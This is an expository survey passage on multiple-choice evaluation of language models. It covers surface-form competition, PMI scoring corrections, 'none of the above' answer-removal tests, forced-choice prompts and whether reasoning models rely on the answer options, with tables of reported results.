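Under text-likelihood scoring, a wrong option can win even when the model gives the right answer more probability overall. Suppose a model gives the right meaning a probability of 0.36, split equally over three wordings, and gives one wrong option 0.20. If the test lists only one of the right wordings, that option scores 0.12 and the wrong one wins.

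Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not listed, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

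Competition between wordings can make a model appear to prefer options that fit the question, though it does not create such a preference. The key loses probability, and if the model then errs, it picks the most probable distractor, which usually fits the question. In the nurse-and-patient item, "nurse" could be chosen this way, but "window" rarely would be.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition cannot have changed an answer. All the probability that falls outside the listed options might belong to other wordings of the runner-up. If even that would not be enough to overtake the leader, competition made no difference:

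$$1 - \sum_i P(\text{option}_i) < P(\text{leader}) - P(\text{runner-up})$$

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is too small to close the gap of 0.20. In the example with 0.12 and 0.20, up to 0.68 is left and the gap is 0.08, so competition could have decided the answer.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options with letters and gave one worked example, all six models put nearly all their probability on the letters. Competition between wordings therefore cannot explain many errors when answers are scored by letter.

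In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after translating it into Spanish and back. The two models should have learned the same facts, but the first scored 72.3 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, and the second scored 70.0. The gap on HellaSwag was 4.4 points.

The researchers then had another model paraphrase the options. When they replaced only the key with its most probable paraphrase, accuracy on science questions rose by about 8 to 14 points, depending on the size of the model. When they replaced only the distractors, accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that many recorded errors are mismatches of wording. But choosing the most probable of several wordings for only the key or only the distractors is bound to favour those options,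 so the direction of both changes was almost certain in advance.

Giving every option its best wording is a fairer comparison, and it changed the scores much less. The small English model went from 72.3 to 70.5 per cent on ARC-Easy, and the largest one from 54.4 to 56.7 on the harder ARC-Challenge. Awkward wording had evidently made both distractors and keys less likely to be chosen. But the two English models now scored within 0.1 points of each other on ARC-Easy, so wording can distort a comparison between models without making either look much worse overall.

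### Dividing by the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues tried to correct for this with the subtraction that *OLMES* lists, using a neutral text such as "the answer is:" in place of the question. As a single ratio, the score is

$$\text{corrected score} = \log \frac{P(\text{option} \mid \text{stem})}{P(\text{option} \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

Suppose that after the neutral text, the right wording in the earlier example has a probability of 0.01 and the wrong option 0.04. The question makes the right wording 12 times as probable and the wrong option only 5 times, so the right wording now scores higher. But if the wrong option also starts at 0.01, the question makes it 20 times as probable, and it still scores higher. The correction does not add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing.

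With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on ARC-Easy and from 57.6 to 53.5 per cent on HellaSwag, where averaging over tokens gave 77.2 per cent.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains to less competition between wordings. To test this, they reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. The original version compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, they put each option first and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after it. The model then scores the same words each time, which removes the competition. They report that ordinary probability scoring did better on the reversed version, but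 in their figures accuracy rose for only four of eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one, with an average gain of 0.7 points. The correction gained 2.9 points on the original version, so some of its benefit may come from elsewhere, although the reversed sentences are also less natural.

The correction does not remove the effect of semantic fit and can even strengthen it, because it uses pointwise mutual information, the ratio linguists use to measure how strongly two words are associated. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the correction also penalises an answer that is right for many different questions, because such an answer is already probable without the stem.

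They found that the correction helped whenever the prompt did not list the options, but usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest instruction-tuned models when the options were listed. Testers still use it selectively. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, applies it to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but divides by length on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The scoring rule may also change which distractor seems to attract a model. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules gave the same answer only about 60 per cent of the time.

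### When the familiar option is right

A preference for familiar wording can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-3 pick the option with the highest probability after the neutral text, without seeing the question. It got 43.5 per cent of HellaSwag, 36.2 per cent of ARC-Easy and only 10.6 per cent of OpenBookQA right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing on each. However, this rule also favours short options.

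*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* measures how common the concepts in the options are, rather than their exact words. A program combines all the options of a question, without the stem, into one search query and retrieves the five most similar passages from Wikipedia. It then assigns each passage to the option it most resembles. If three of the five passages are closest to "Paris", that option has a prevalence of 60 per cent.

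The researchers applied this to university questions on biopsychology and immunopharmacology and to SciQ, a set of science questions. They also had language models write new distractors for the same questions and keys. The table shows how often the most prevalent option was the key.

| Source of distractors | Biopsychology, 3 options | Biopsychology, 4 options | Immunopharmacology, 4 options | SciQ, 4 options |
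|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing baseline | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Original test | 34.2% | 30.9% | 27.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.3% | 30.9% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4% | 25.2% | 28.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 80B | 42.0% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.3% | 24.8% | 24.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.2% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 19.4% |

With the original distractors, the gain over guessing ranges from 0.9 to 9.0 points. The 9-point gain on SciQ is more than six standard errors, but the 2.4 points on immunopharmacology could easily be due to chance.

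The SciQ column shows how much scores can depend on the distractors. With the same questions and correct answers, a test-taker who always chose the most prevalent concept would score 39 per cent with Qwen3 80B's distractors and 19 per cent with GPT-OSS's. The higher score would look like knowledge and the lower one like a tendency to choose plausible wrong answers, although the test-taker used the same method both times.

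When the search query included the question stem, the most prevalent option was the correct answer on 68.7 per cent of the original SciQ items, so a procedure that only matches passages by similarity can answer about two-thirds of them without reasoning.

The study shows that this cue exists but did not test whether language models use it, since the models wrote distractors and did not answer the questions. The effect also depends on the collection of texts, and it did not appear consistently in BEIR, which is larger and more varied than Wikipedia. Concepts common in Wikipedia were not the ones people expected the public to recognise, and on some question sets people tended to pick the less prevalent ones.

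### Literal and figurative readings inside a model

An idiom gives a model two coherent readings of the same words. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, looked for the parts of a model that support each reading. They used 245 idioms that also make literal sense, in unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" or "sick" would continue the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" the literal one. For each reading of an idiom, they took 20 likely next words and added up the probabilities the model gave them. They mainly tested Llama 3.2 1B and repeated the key tests on three other models.

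These models process text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at each word. The researchers switched off one part at a time by replacing its activity at the idiom with an average over all the idioms. In the first four layers, this generally made the figurative words less probable and the literal ones more probable. Switching off attention in the second layer lowered the figurative total by 0.30 and raised the literal total by 0.16. In later layers it made little difference.

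Next, they copied the activity of the early feed-forward blocks and 20 attention heads from the idiom sentence into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, the figurative total rose by 0.17 and the literal total fell by 0.29. Copying the activity of randomly chosen parts changed almost nothing. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

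The literal reading is still present after this early stage. In the middle layers, the word "because" mainly passes on the figurative reading, while a more direct route from the idiom to the end of the sentence favours the literal one. Removing the literal reading from the direct route lowered the literal total by up to 0.25, whereas removing the figurative reading from it lowered the figurative total by at most 0.10.

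A preceding sentence influences whether the model favours the figurative or the literal reading from the early layers onwards. After "His breath rattled after every step", which points to death, switching off an early feed-forward block lowered the figurative total by as much as 0.62. After "The vending machine ate his coins", the largest drop was 0.33, apparently because the literal context had already weakened the figurative reading. Attention in the fourth to eighth layers then strengthened the literal reading. When the researchers gave these layers information from the opposite context, the model's predictions moved towards the other reading.

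Relying on learned association is not a mistake in itself. In this study, it leads to the usual meaning of the idiom, while combining the words one by one leads to the literal alternative. Association gives the wrong answer for the nurse-and-patient sentence, where combining the words gives the right one.

Oh and colleagues' results also suggest how a model that has retrieved the figurative meaning could still favour a literal option, as in Ye and colleagues' translation test. But the models in Oh and colleagues' study were continuing sentences, not choosing among options. For the tests with context, the researchers kept only the cases in which the context had moved the model's predictions in the right direction, so these tests show how models resolve an ambiguity rather than how they get it wrong. Oh and colleagues also warn that switching off or replacing parts of a model can put it into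 states that never occur in normal use.

### Rival explanations

A model may pick the option that fits only because it does not know the answer. To check this, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that suits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, one describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. When the models were given only the names, they got between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. For many of the questions they got wrong, they answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact on its own.

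Missing knowledge cannot explain those errors, but a failure to compare the two candidates could. Association is the better explanation only if the model's wrong answers mostly name the scientist more strongly linked to the description. Missing knowledge and association can also combine to cause errors, because on most tests the option that fits is the best guess for a model that lacks the fact.

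Small models can fail to connect options with their letters. Qian and colleagues compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in one respect, to see which tracked a model's progress in training more reliably. Letter scoring was more reliable in only 20 per cent of its comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters and 38 per cent for models with 7 to 9 billion. Two of the older models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested put nearly all their probability on the letters, yet were more accurate when the prompt did not list the options.

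But if poor binding caused the errors, they should spread over all the distractors once the tester rotates the options, instead of staying on "nurse". Poor binding is therefore more likely to hide a preference for fit than to create one.

The last rival explanation is instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests and give helpful answers. If the people or programs that rate its answers reward text that sounds sensible, the model may learn to prefer options that sound sensible. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Michaelov and colleagues found a preference for related words in base models, and Janeiro and colleagues found sensitivity to wording in models they had trained from scratch on ordinary text. Instruction tuning could still strengthen or weaken the preference. Wiegreffe and colleagues could not settle its effect on scoring because they had no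 directly comparable pair of models. A proper test would compare one model before and after tuning, using the same items and scoring method, with the options rotated. If tuning strengthens the preference, the share of errors on distractors that fit should rise, even if the total number of errors falls.

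## What models choose when the correct answer is missing

Removing the correct answer from a question's options tests how a model chooses. Suppose a model correctly answers that the patient bandaged the wound, and is then asked again with the options "nurse", "surgeon", "window" and "none of the above". If it worked out the answer from the sentence, it should pick "none of the above". If it picks whichever listed option fits best, it should pick "nurse", the most plausible wrong option.

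The test is informative only on items that the model gets right when the correct answer is an option. A model that chose "nurse" over "patient" will probably choose "nurse" again when "patient" is removed. Picking "none of the above" doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because it can rule out the three distractors without knowing who did the bandaging.

The item also needs one correct answer, not just a best one. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a question about what to call an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure. The keyed answer is "a fetus", but if that option is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice.

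### Medical questions without their answers

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. The researchers prompted all six models to reason step by step.

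| Model | Type | Correct, original | Correct, key replaced | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | other | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | other | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | other | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | other | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

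The two reasoning models lost 12.5 points on average, and the other four lost 33.8. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medical facts have not changed, and that a drop in score suggests pattern matching.

With only 68 questions, the larger losses are too big to be luck, but the smaller losses and the comparisons between models are uncertain. The researchers report that even DeepSeek-R1's loss was statistically significant. In an exact version of the test they used, a net loss of six questions is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the model lost six and gained none. The difference between o3-mini's loss and Claude's could well be due to chance. The printed confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they may come from a different number of questions.

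A much larger, earlier study, *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), gives a similar ranking. It made the same kind of replacement in 13,346 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell from 72 to 60 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-70B, from 89 to 65 for o3-mini, from 84 to 58 for GPT-4o and from 86 to 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among models that got more than half of the original questions right, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the least. The losses are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers screened the questions with a script that looked for existing options such as "all of the above" and would have missed items like the one about the embryo.

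### What a lower score could mean

Even on sound items, a model may fail to pick the none option for reasons other than best-fit choice:

| Explanation | What the model does | What should raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit choice | Accepts a distractor because it suits the question | Replacing the distractors with unrelated options |
| Reluctance to reject the question | Assumes that it has to pick one of the answers offered | Telling the model that the answer may be missing |
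| Dislike of the none option | Avoids the phrase itself | Rewording it, or letting the model reject the list in its own words |

Picking the strongest distractor doesn't show that a model mistook it for the correct answer. A model that recognizes that every option is wrong would also pick the strongest distractor if it treated the question as requiring a choice.

### The wording of the none option

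The new option may be unfamiliar to models. Tam and colleagues found a none option in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 2.5 per cent. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such options are common in tests in general but rarely correct, so a model could learn to avoid them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9 per cent after the replacement, far below chance, so it must have avoided the none option or favoured the distractors.

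Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on two versions of MMLU questions. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1 to 60.3. When it replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to the originals. So the phrase doesn't confuse models in general, but a model that always avoided choosing it would show the same pattern.

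Changing the wording had some effect on accuracy. Llama 8B was right 13 per cent of the time with "Answer not found" and 32 per cent with "None of the above". GPT-4o-mini was right between 38 and 49 per cent of the time across four wordings. No wording brought any of the three models tested above 50 per cent.

Training on items with none options helped more. In Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent when the none option was correct, and lowered it from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent when that option was wrong. The trained model evidently chose "none" more often, whether or not it was right. But accuracy rose much more in the first case than it fell in the second, so the model could distinguish the two cases to some extent.

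The best evidence against the idea that models are biased against choosing "none of these" comes from *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). They removed the correct answers from reading questions about long articles and tested eleven models on two versions. One version listed "none of these" as an option, while the other left it off the list but said in the instructions that models could answer "none". All eleven models did better when the option was listed, whereas a bias against it should have made them do worse. Qwen3-8B chose a wrong answer 46 per cent of the time with the option listed and 98 per cent without it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 10 and 12 per cent.

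Some models overused the option. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 27 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was still listed. The researchers turned off the models' thinking modes where they could, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

The none option's position could also affect what models choose, since testers often put it last. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about videos, with the none option in every position. The models still mostly chose distractors.

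### Replacing an option at random

If "none of the above" is always correct, a model can score 100 per cent by always choosing it. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) avoids this by replacing a randomly chosen option with "none of the above", so a question with k options loses its correct answer about 1/k of the time. It uses a classifier to identify questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, which make up about 20 per cent of MMLU, and leaves them unchanged.

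The researchers applied the method to seven benchmarks and tested 18 open-weight models. Average accuracy fell by about 12 points, from 70.8 to 58.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, 19.7 points, while a related model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only 7.3. The drop was no smaller for larger models.

The average fall in score understates the effect of removing the correct answer. If only a quarter of items lose their correct answer and the rest are unaffected, a fall of 12 points overall means a fall of about 49 points on that quarter. Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 74.7 per cent, so failing every item without a correct answer would lower its score by about 18.7 points. Its score fell by more than that, so some of the loss probably came from items that still had their correct answer, perhaps because the model chose "none" by mistake.

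Elhady and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps, using MMLU and two of its revised versions. The average loss was 5.6 points without it and 5.2 with it, and they conclude that it does not reduce the loss. But their figures differ by type of model:

| Type of model | Average loss, direct answer | Average loss, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 5.0 | 3.3 |
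| Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 4.2 | 2.3 |

Written reasoning seems to have helped the models trained to follow instructions or to reason, and hurt the others. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the direct prompts included five worked examples, usually including at least one where "none" was correct, while the reasoning prompts had no examples. Even with written reasoning, GPT-4o lost 3.9 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 8.2. These results suggest that reasoning makes models more robust to a "none" option, although *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that such an option narrows reasoning models' lead over other models.

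### When the prompt demands a choice

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models only two options, both wrong, with no "none of the above". In one item, the model had to calculate 0 + 0 and "respond solely with A or B", where A was 1 and B was 4. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the right answer anyway. The table shows some of the results on simple arithmetic. The warning in the table was a sentence telling the model that the answer might not be among the options.

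| Model | Success, correct answer listed | Both wrong, with warning | Both wrong, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 86.4% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, post-trained | 89.1% | 53% | 16% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 92% |
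| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 86.4% | 30% | 12% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, further trained on feedback | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o chose 1 or 4 as the answer to 0 + 0 because its instruction allowed no other reply, not because it got the sum wrong. A one-sentence warning changed almost all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. When the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still followed the instruction. Semantic fit can't explain this, because no noun is a plausible answer to a sum. Scores rose when the researchers dropped the instruction or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

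Góral and colleagues conclude that training models to be helpful can make them less likely to question a flawed task. In two of the three families they compared, Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5, the base models mostly did better than the post-trained ones. In the third, DeepSeekMath, instruction tuning lowered the score but further training raised it to 100 per cent. The base models' success may also come partly from not following instructions. A model that continues "0 + 0" with "0" instead of giving the requested letter gets full credit, whether or not it detected that the options were wrong.

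The researchers also report that larger models reject wrong options more often. In the Llama 3.1 family, success rose steadily with size when the models were given a warning. Without one, the 70B model did better than the 405B model, so greater size did not reliably help.

The video study also found that the prompt affected how often models rejected all the options. Under an ordinary prompt, no model did so more than 2.4 per cent of the time on either of the study's two benchmarks. When the prompt allowed "none" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 44 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 35 per cent on the other.

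### The least incorrect option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested whether models also accept wrong options when judging them one at a time. If they do, reluctance to reject a question can't be the whole explanation. The test used general and medical knowledge questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every order of the options, to exclude as far as possible correct answers that came from lucky guesses or a habit of choosing certain positions.

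The researchers then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On the general questions, GPT-4o accepted 95 per cent of the correct options but rejected only 73 per cent of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97 and 42 per cent. Both models had consistently preferred the correct option to these wrong ones, yet they called many of the wrong ones true. A general habit of answering "yes" would contribute to this, but it would not explain why they accepted correct options so much more often.

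When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, GPT-4o chose it 60 per cent of the time and Llama 3 70B chose it 23 per cent of the time. To reach that answer by elimination, a model has to reject all three wrong options. If GPT-4o rejected each one independently with a probability of 0.73, it would reject all three in 0.73³, or 39 per cent, of questions. The actual rate is higher, which suggests that the wrong options it accepts are concentrated in certain questions, or that seeing the options together helps.

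Wang and colleagues offer further evidence that models treat several options as partly correct, but it is weaker:

- The models' average confidence in the most attractive wrong option was 84 to 99 per cent of their confidence in the key. But the researchers calculated it only from cases in which the model had accepted a wrong option, which makes a high figure likely.
- On questions that a model had missed, they asked it to select every correct option. It included the key 79 to 94 per cent of the time. A model that selected all the options would score 100.
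- They replaced the wrong option that a model had chosen with meaningless text. The model then picked the key in 31 to 58 per cent of cases, when guessing among the three remaining options would give 33.

A more direct test keeps the "none of the above" option and changes only the distractors. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), researchers removed every correct choice from each list of options. When the remaining choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, models picked "none of the above" in 93 to 100 per cent of lists. When the remaining choices were the question's own distractors, models picked it in 79 to 88 per cent of lists on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, but in only 7 to 37 per cent on a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

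Both versions used the same phrase and let the models reject the list. The models rejected unrelated choices almost every time but often accepted plausible ones. A general tendency to avoid rejecting the list or choosing the none option doesn't explain that difference, so the plausibility of the distractors must matter. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models could work out the correct answer and chose a plausible one anyway, since a model that can't answer a legal question can still rule out an unrelated choice.

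### Newer models on questions they can solve

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, address this problem by counting only questions that a model had solved in all three of its original runs. They used mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, removed the answer marked correct (the key), and let the model choose one of the nine remaining options or answer "ABSTAIN". They also removed 119 of the 1,237 questions because the key was doubtful or another option might be correct. One of these was about the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The key was 1:04, but the options also included 15:60, which is also correct.

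Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining scored 0. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong option. Kim and Jung tested the last two models with only one of the instructions.

| Model | Told only the scoring rule | Told to abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 12.8% |
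| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 | – | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 19.4% |

Telling the models that the answer might be missing cut wrong choices by between a third and 70 per cent, so they made many of these errors by answering as if one of the options had to be right. Even so, the newest models chose a wrong option on roughly 10 or 20 per cent of the questions they had reliably solved.

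The size of the penalty made almost no difference. If a model wants the highest expected score and a wrong answer costs c points, it should answer only when its confidence p satisfies

$$4p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{4+c}$$

Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points raises this threshold from 11 to 33 per cent. The share of wrong choices changed by at most 1.5 percentage points for any model, so few wrong choices can have been guesses that the model rated unlikely to be correct. Some could occur when a model calculates the right number, doesn't find it on the list and treats its calculation as mistaken.

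Models also have an advantage in mathematics, because they can calculate the answer before considering the options. Tam and colleagues found much smaller losses in mathematics than in business ethics. Kim and Jung ran GPT-5-mini at a low reasoning setting on 340 questions from a range of subjects, and it chose a wrong option in 42 per cent of the cases it had previously solved. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of subject alone.

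The swapped version of the nurse-and-patient item could show why a model picks a wrong option instead of "none of the above". It removes the correct answer, "nurse", for *The nurse that the patient visited bandaged the wound*, leaving "patient", "surgeon", "window" and "none of the above". If the model picks "patient", it may have attached the verb to the wrong person. Picking "surgeon", whom the sentence never mentions, would be better evidence that the model prefers plausible options. The tester would need many such items, and would have to confirm that the model picks "none of the above" when all the other options are as irrelevant as "window".

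## How reasoning models deal with plausible wrong options

A reasoning model can work through "The patient that the nurse visited bandaged the wound" clause by clause before choosing an answer. It can also compare the options "patient", "nurse", "surgeon" and "window" with one another, and may reach the right answer without parsing the sentence. This raises three questions: whether reasoning models pick plausible wrong options less often, whether their remaining errors are distributed differently across the options, and whether they avoid plausible wrong options by solving the problem or by comparing the options.

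With reasoning, a model can make fewer errors while a larger share of them are plausible wrong options. Suppose a model without reasoning gets 40 per cent of items wrong and picks the plausible wrong option in half of those errors, or 20 per cent of all items. With reasoning, it gets 10 per cent wrong and picks the plausible wrong option in 80 per cent of those errors, or 8 per cent of all items.

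Most studies of reasoning models report accuracy, which measures how often the models go wrong. For example, in the medical test that replaced the correct answer with a "none of the above" option, the reasoning models lost less accuracy than the others. Far fewer studies report how a model's errors are divided among the wrong options with reasoning switched on and off.

### Options before or after the reasoning

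In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown studied how models avoid wrong options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, school and competition mathematics, and questions about economics. They mainly varied when a model saw the options.

| Arrangement | What happens, in order |
|---|---|
| Free answer | question, reasoning, answer in the model's own words |
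| Ordinary test | question and options, reasoning, letter |
| Late options | question, reasoning, options, letter |
| Options only | options, reasoning, letter |

With late options, reasoning models normally reasoned a second time before giving the letter.

A model that can't answer a question can still guess when it has a list, so the researchers credit the free answers with lucky guesses before comparing. If $A_{\text{options}}$ is accuracy on the ordinary test, $A_{\text{free}}$ is accuracy on free answers and k is the number of options, the exploitation score is

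$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time with four options and 60 per cent without them. Guessing on the 40 per cent that it can't answer would add 10 points, bringing the 60 per cent to 70, so E is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the reasoning models gained even more. OpenAI's o3 must have been an exception, because it answered 77.3 per cent of questions correctly without options, which limited its exploitation score to at most 0.17.

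The three reasoning models with the highest scores all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models answered more than 90 per cent of questions correctly when given options, so the differences in E come mainly from their answers without options. A high score may therefore mean only that a model is bad at answering without options.

"Exploitation" is also a harsh name for some of what E measures, because someone who can't solve an equation still needs some mathematics to substitute each option into it and see which one works. The way free answers were marked also adds to the gap. A program compared each number with the key and counted extra digits as an error if they didn't match, so a model that answered 3.1416 when the key was 3.14 would be marked wrong, even though it would have no trouble picking 3.14 from a list.

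Raman and colleagues use the late options to separate out some of these effects. They count a model as right if it answered correctly either in its own words or after seeing the options late, and call this accuracy $A_S$. Then they subtract whatever the model could do with the options alone:

$$E_{\text{QMC}} = (A_{\text{options}} - A_{\text{options only}}) - \left(A_S - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

For example, if a model scored 90 per cent on the ordinary test, 35 per cent with options only and 65 per cent for $A_S$, the value would be 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive value. The Qwen3 reasoning models, with their thinking turned off for the final choice, had higher values than any ordinary model.

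At least some of a reasoning model's right answers depend on having the options while it reasons, but it may not compare options on every question. If it gives the same right answer with and without the options, it may have solved the problem both times.

### What reasoning models do with the options alone

In the options-only test, the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning model. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing an everyday task, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80 per cent.

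On some benchmarks, however, models scored below chance. Most of these tests were not originally multiple-choice, and several use distractors taken from the wrong answers of 60 open models. Another model may favor such answers even without being given the question.

Replacing one option with "No other option is correct" made it harder to find the right answer from the options alone. The new option was correct a quarter of the time, but reasoning models chose it 55.8 per cent of the time and ordinary models 30.1 per cent. The reasoning models' lead over ordinary models shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 points. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question and the new option as the usual answer to trick questions.

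When the models had the question too, most of them used the none option more selectively:

| Model | Type | Chose "none" when it was correct | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | reasoning | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | reasoning | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | reasoning | 44% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 36% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | other | 46% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | other | 36% | 16% |

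DeepSeek-R1-70B was trained from a Llama model of the same size, so its advantage over Llama 3 70B may be partly due to training on reasoning. But even DeepSeek-R1-70B missed the none option 42 per cent of the time when it was the right answer. QwQ-32B was about as likely to choose the none option when it was wrong as when it was right, so a reasoning model does not always choose correctly between the none option and the others.

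Models still beat chance from the options alone when the distractors were harder. Raman and colleagues compare MMLU, which has four options per question, with MMLU-Pro, which has ten. They rescale options-only accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Accuracies of 32.5 per cent on MMLU and 19 per cent on MMLU-Pro both become 0.10. Nearly all the ordinary models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though typically still 0.05 to 0.10, while two Mistral models scored higher. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than ordinary models did on MMLU.

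Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that reasoning improved accuracy less often when models saw only the answer options, without the question. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, having each model answer both directly and after reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was shown, and in 15 when it was not. GPT-5 Mini's options-only accuracy rose only slightly when the researchers set it to reason for longer.

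The two results are compatible. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* compared different kinds of model, all of which wrote out reasoning in the options-only test. Reasoning models may know more, or their training may have made them better at judging options, whether or not they write anything first. Some of the 12 models in the other study were also ordinary ones that the researchers had told to reason step by step.

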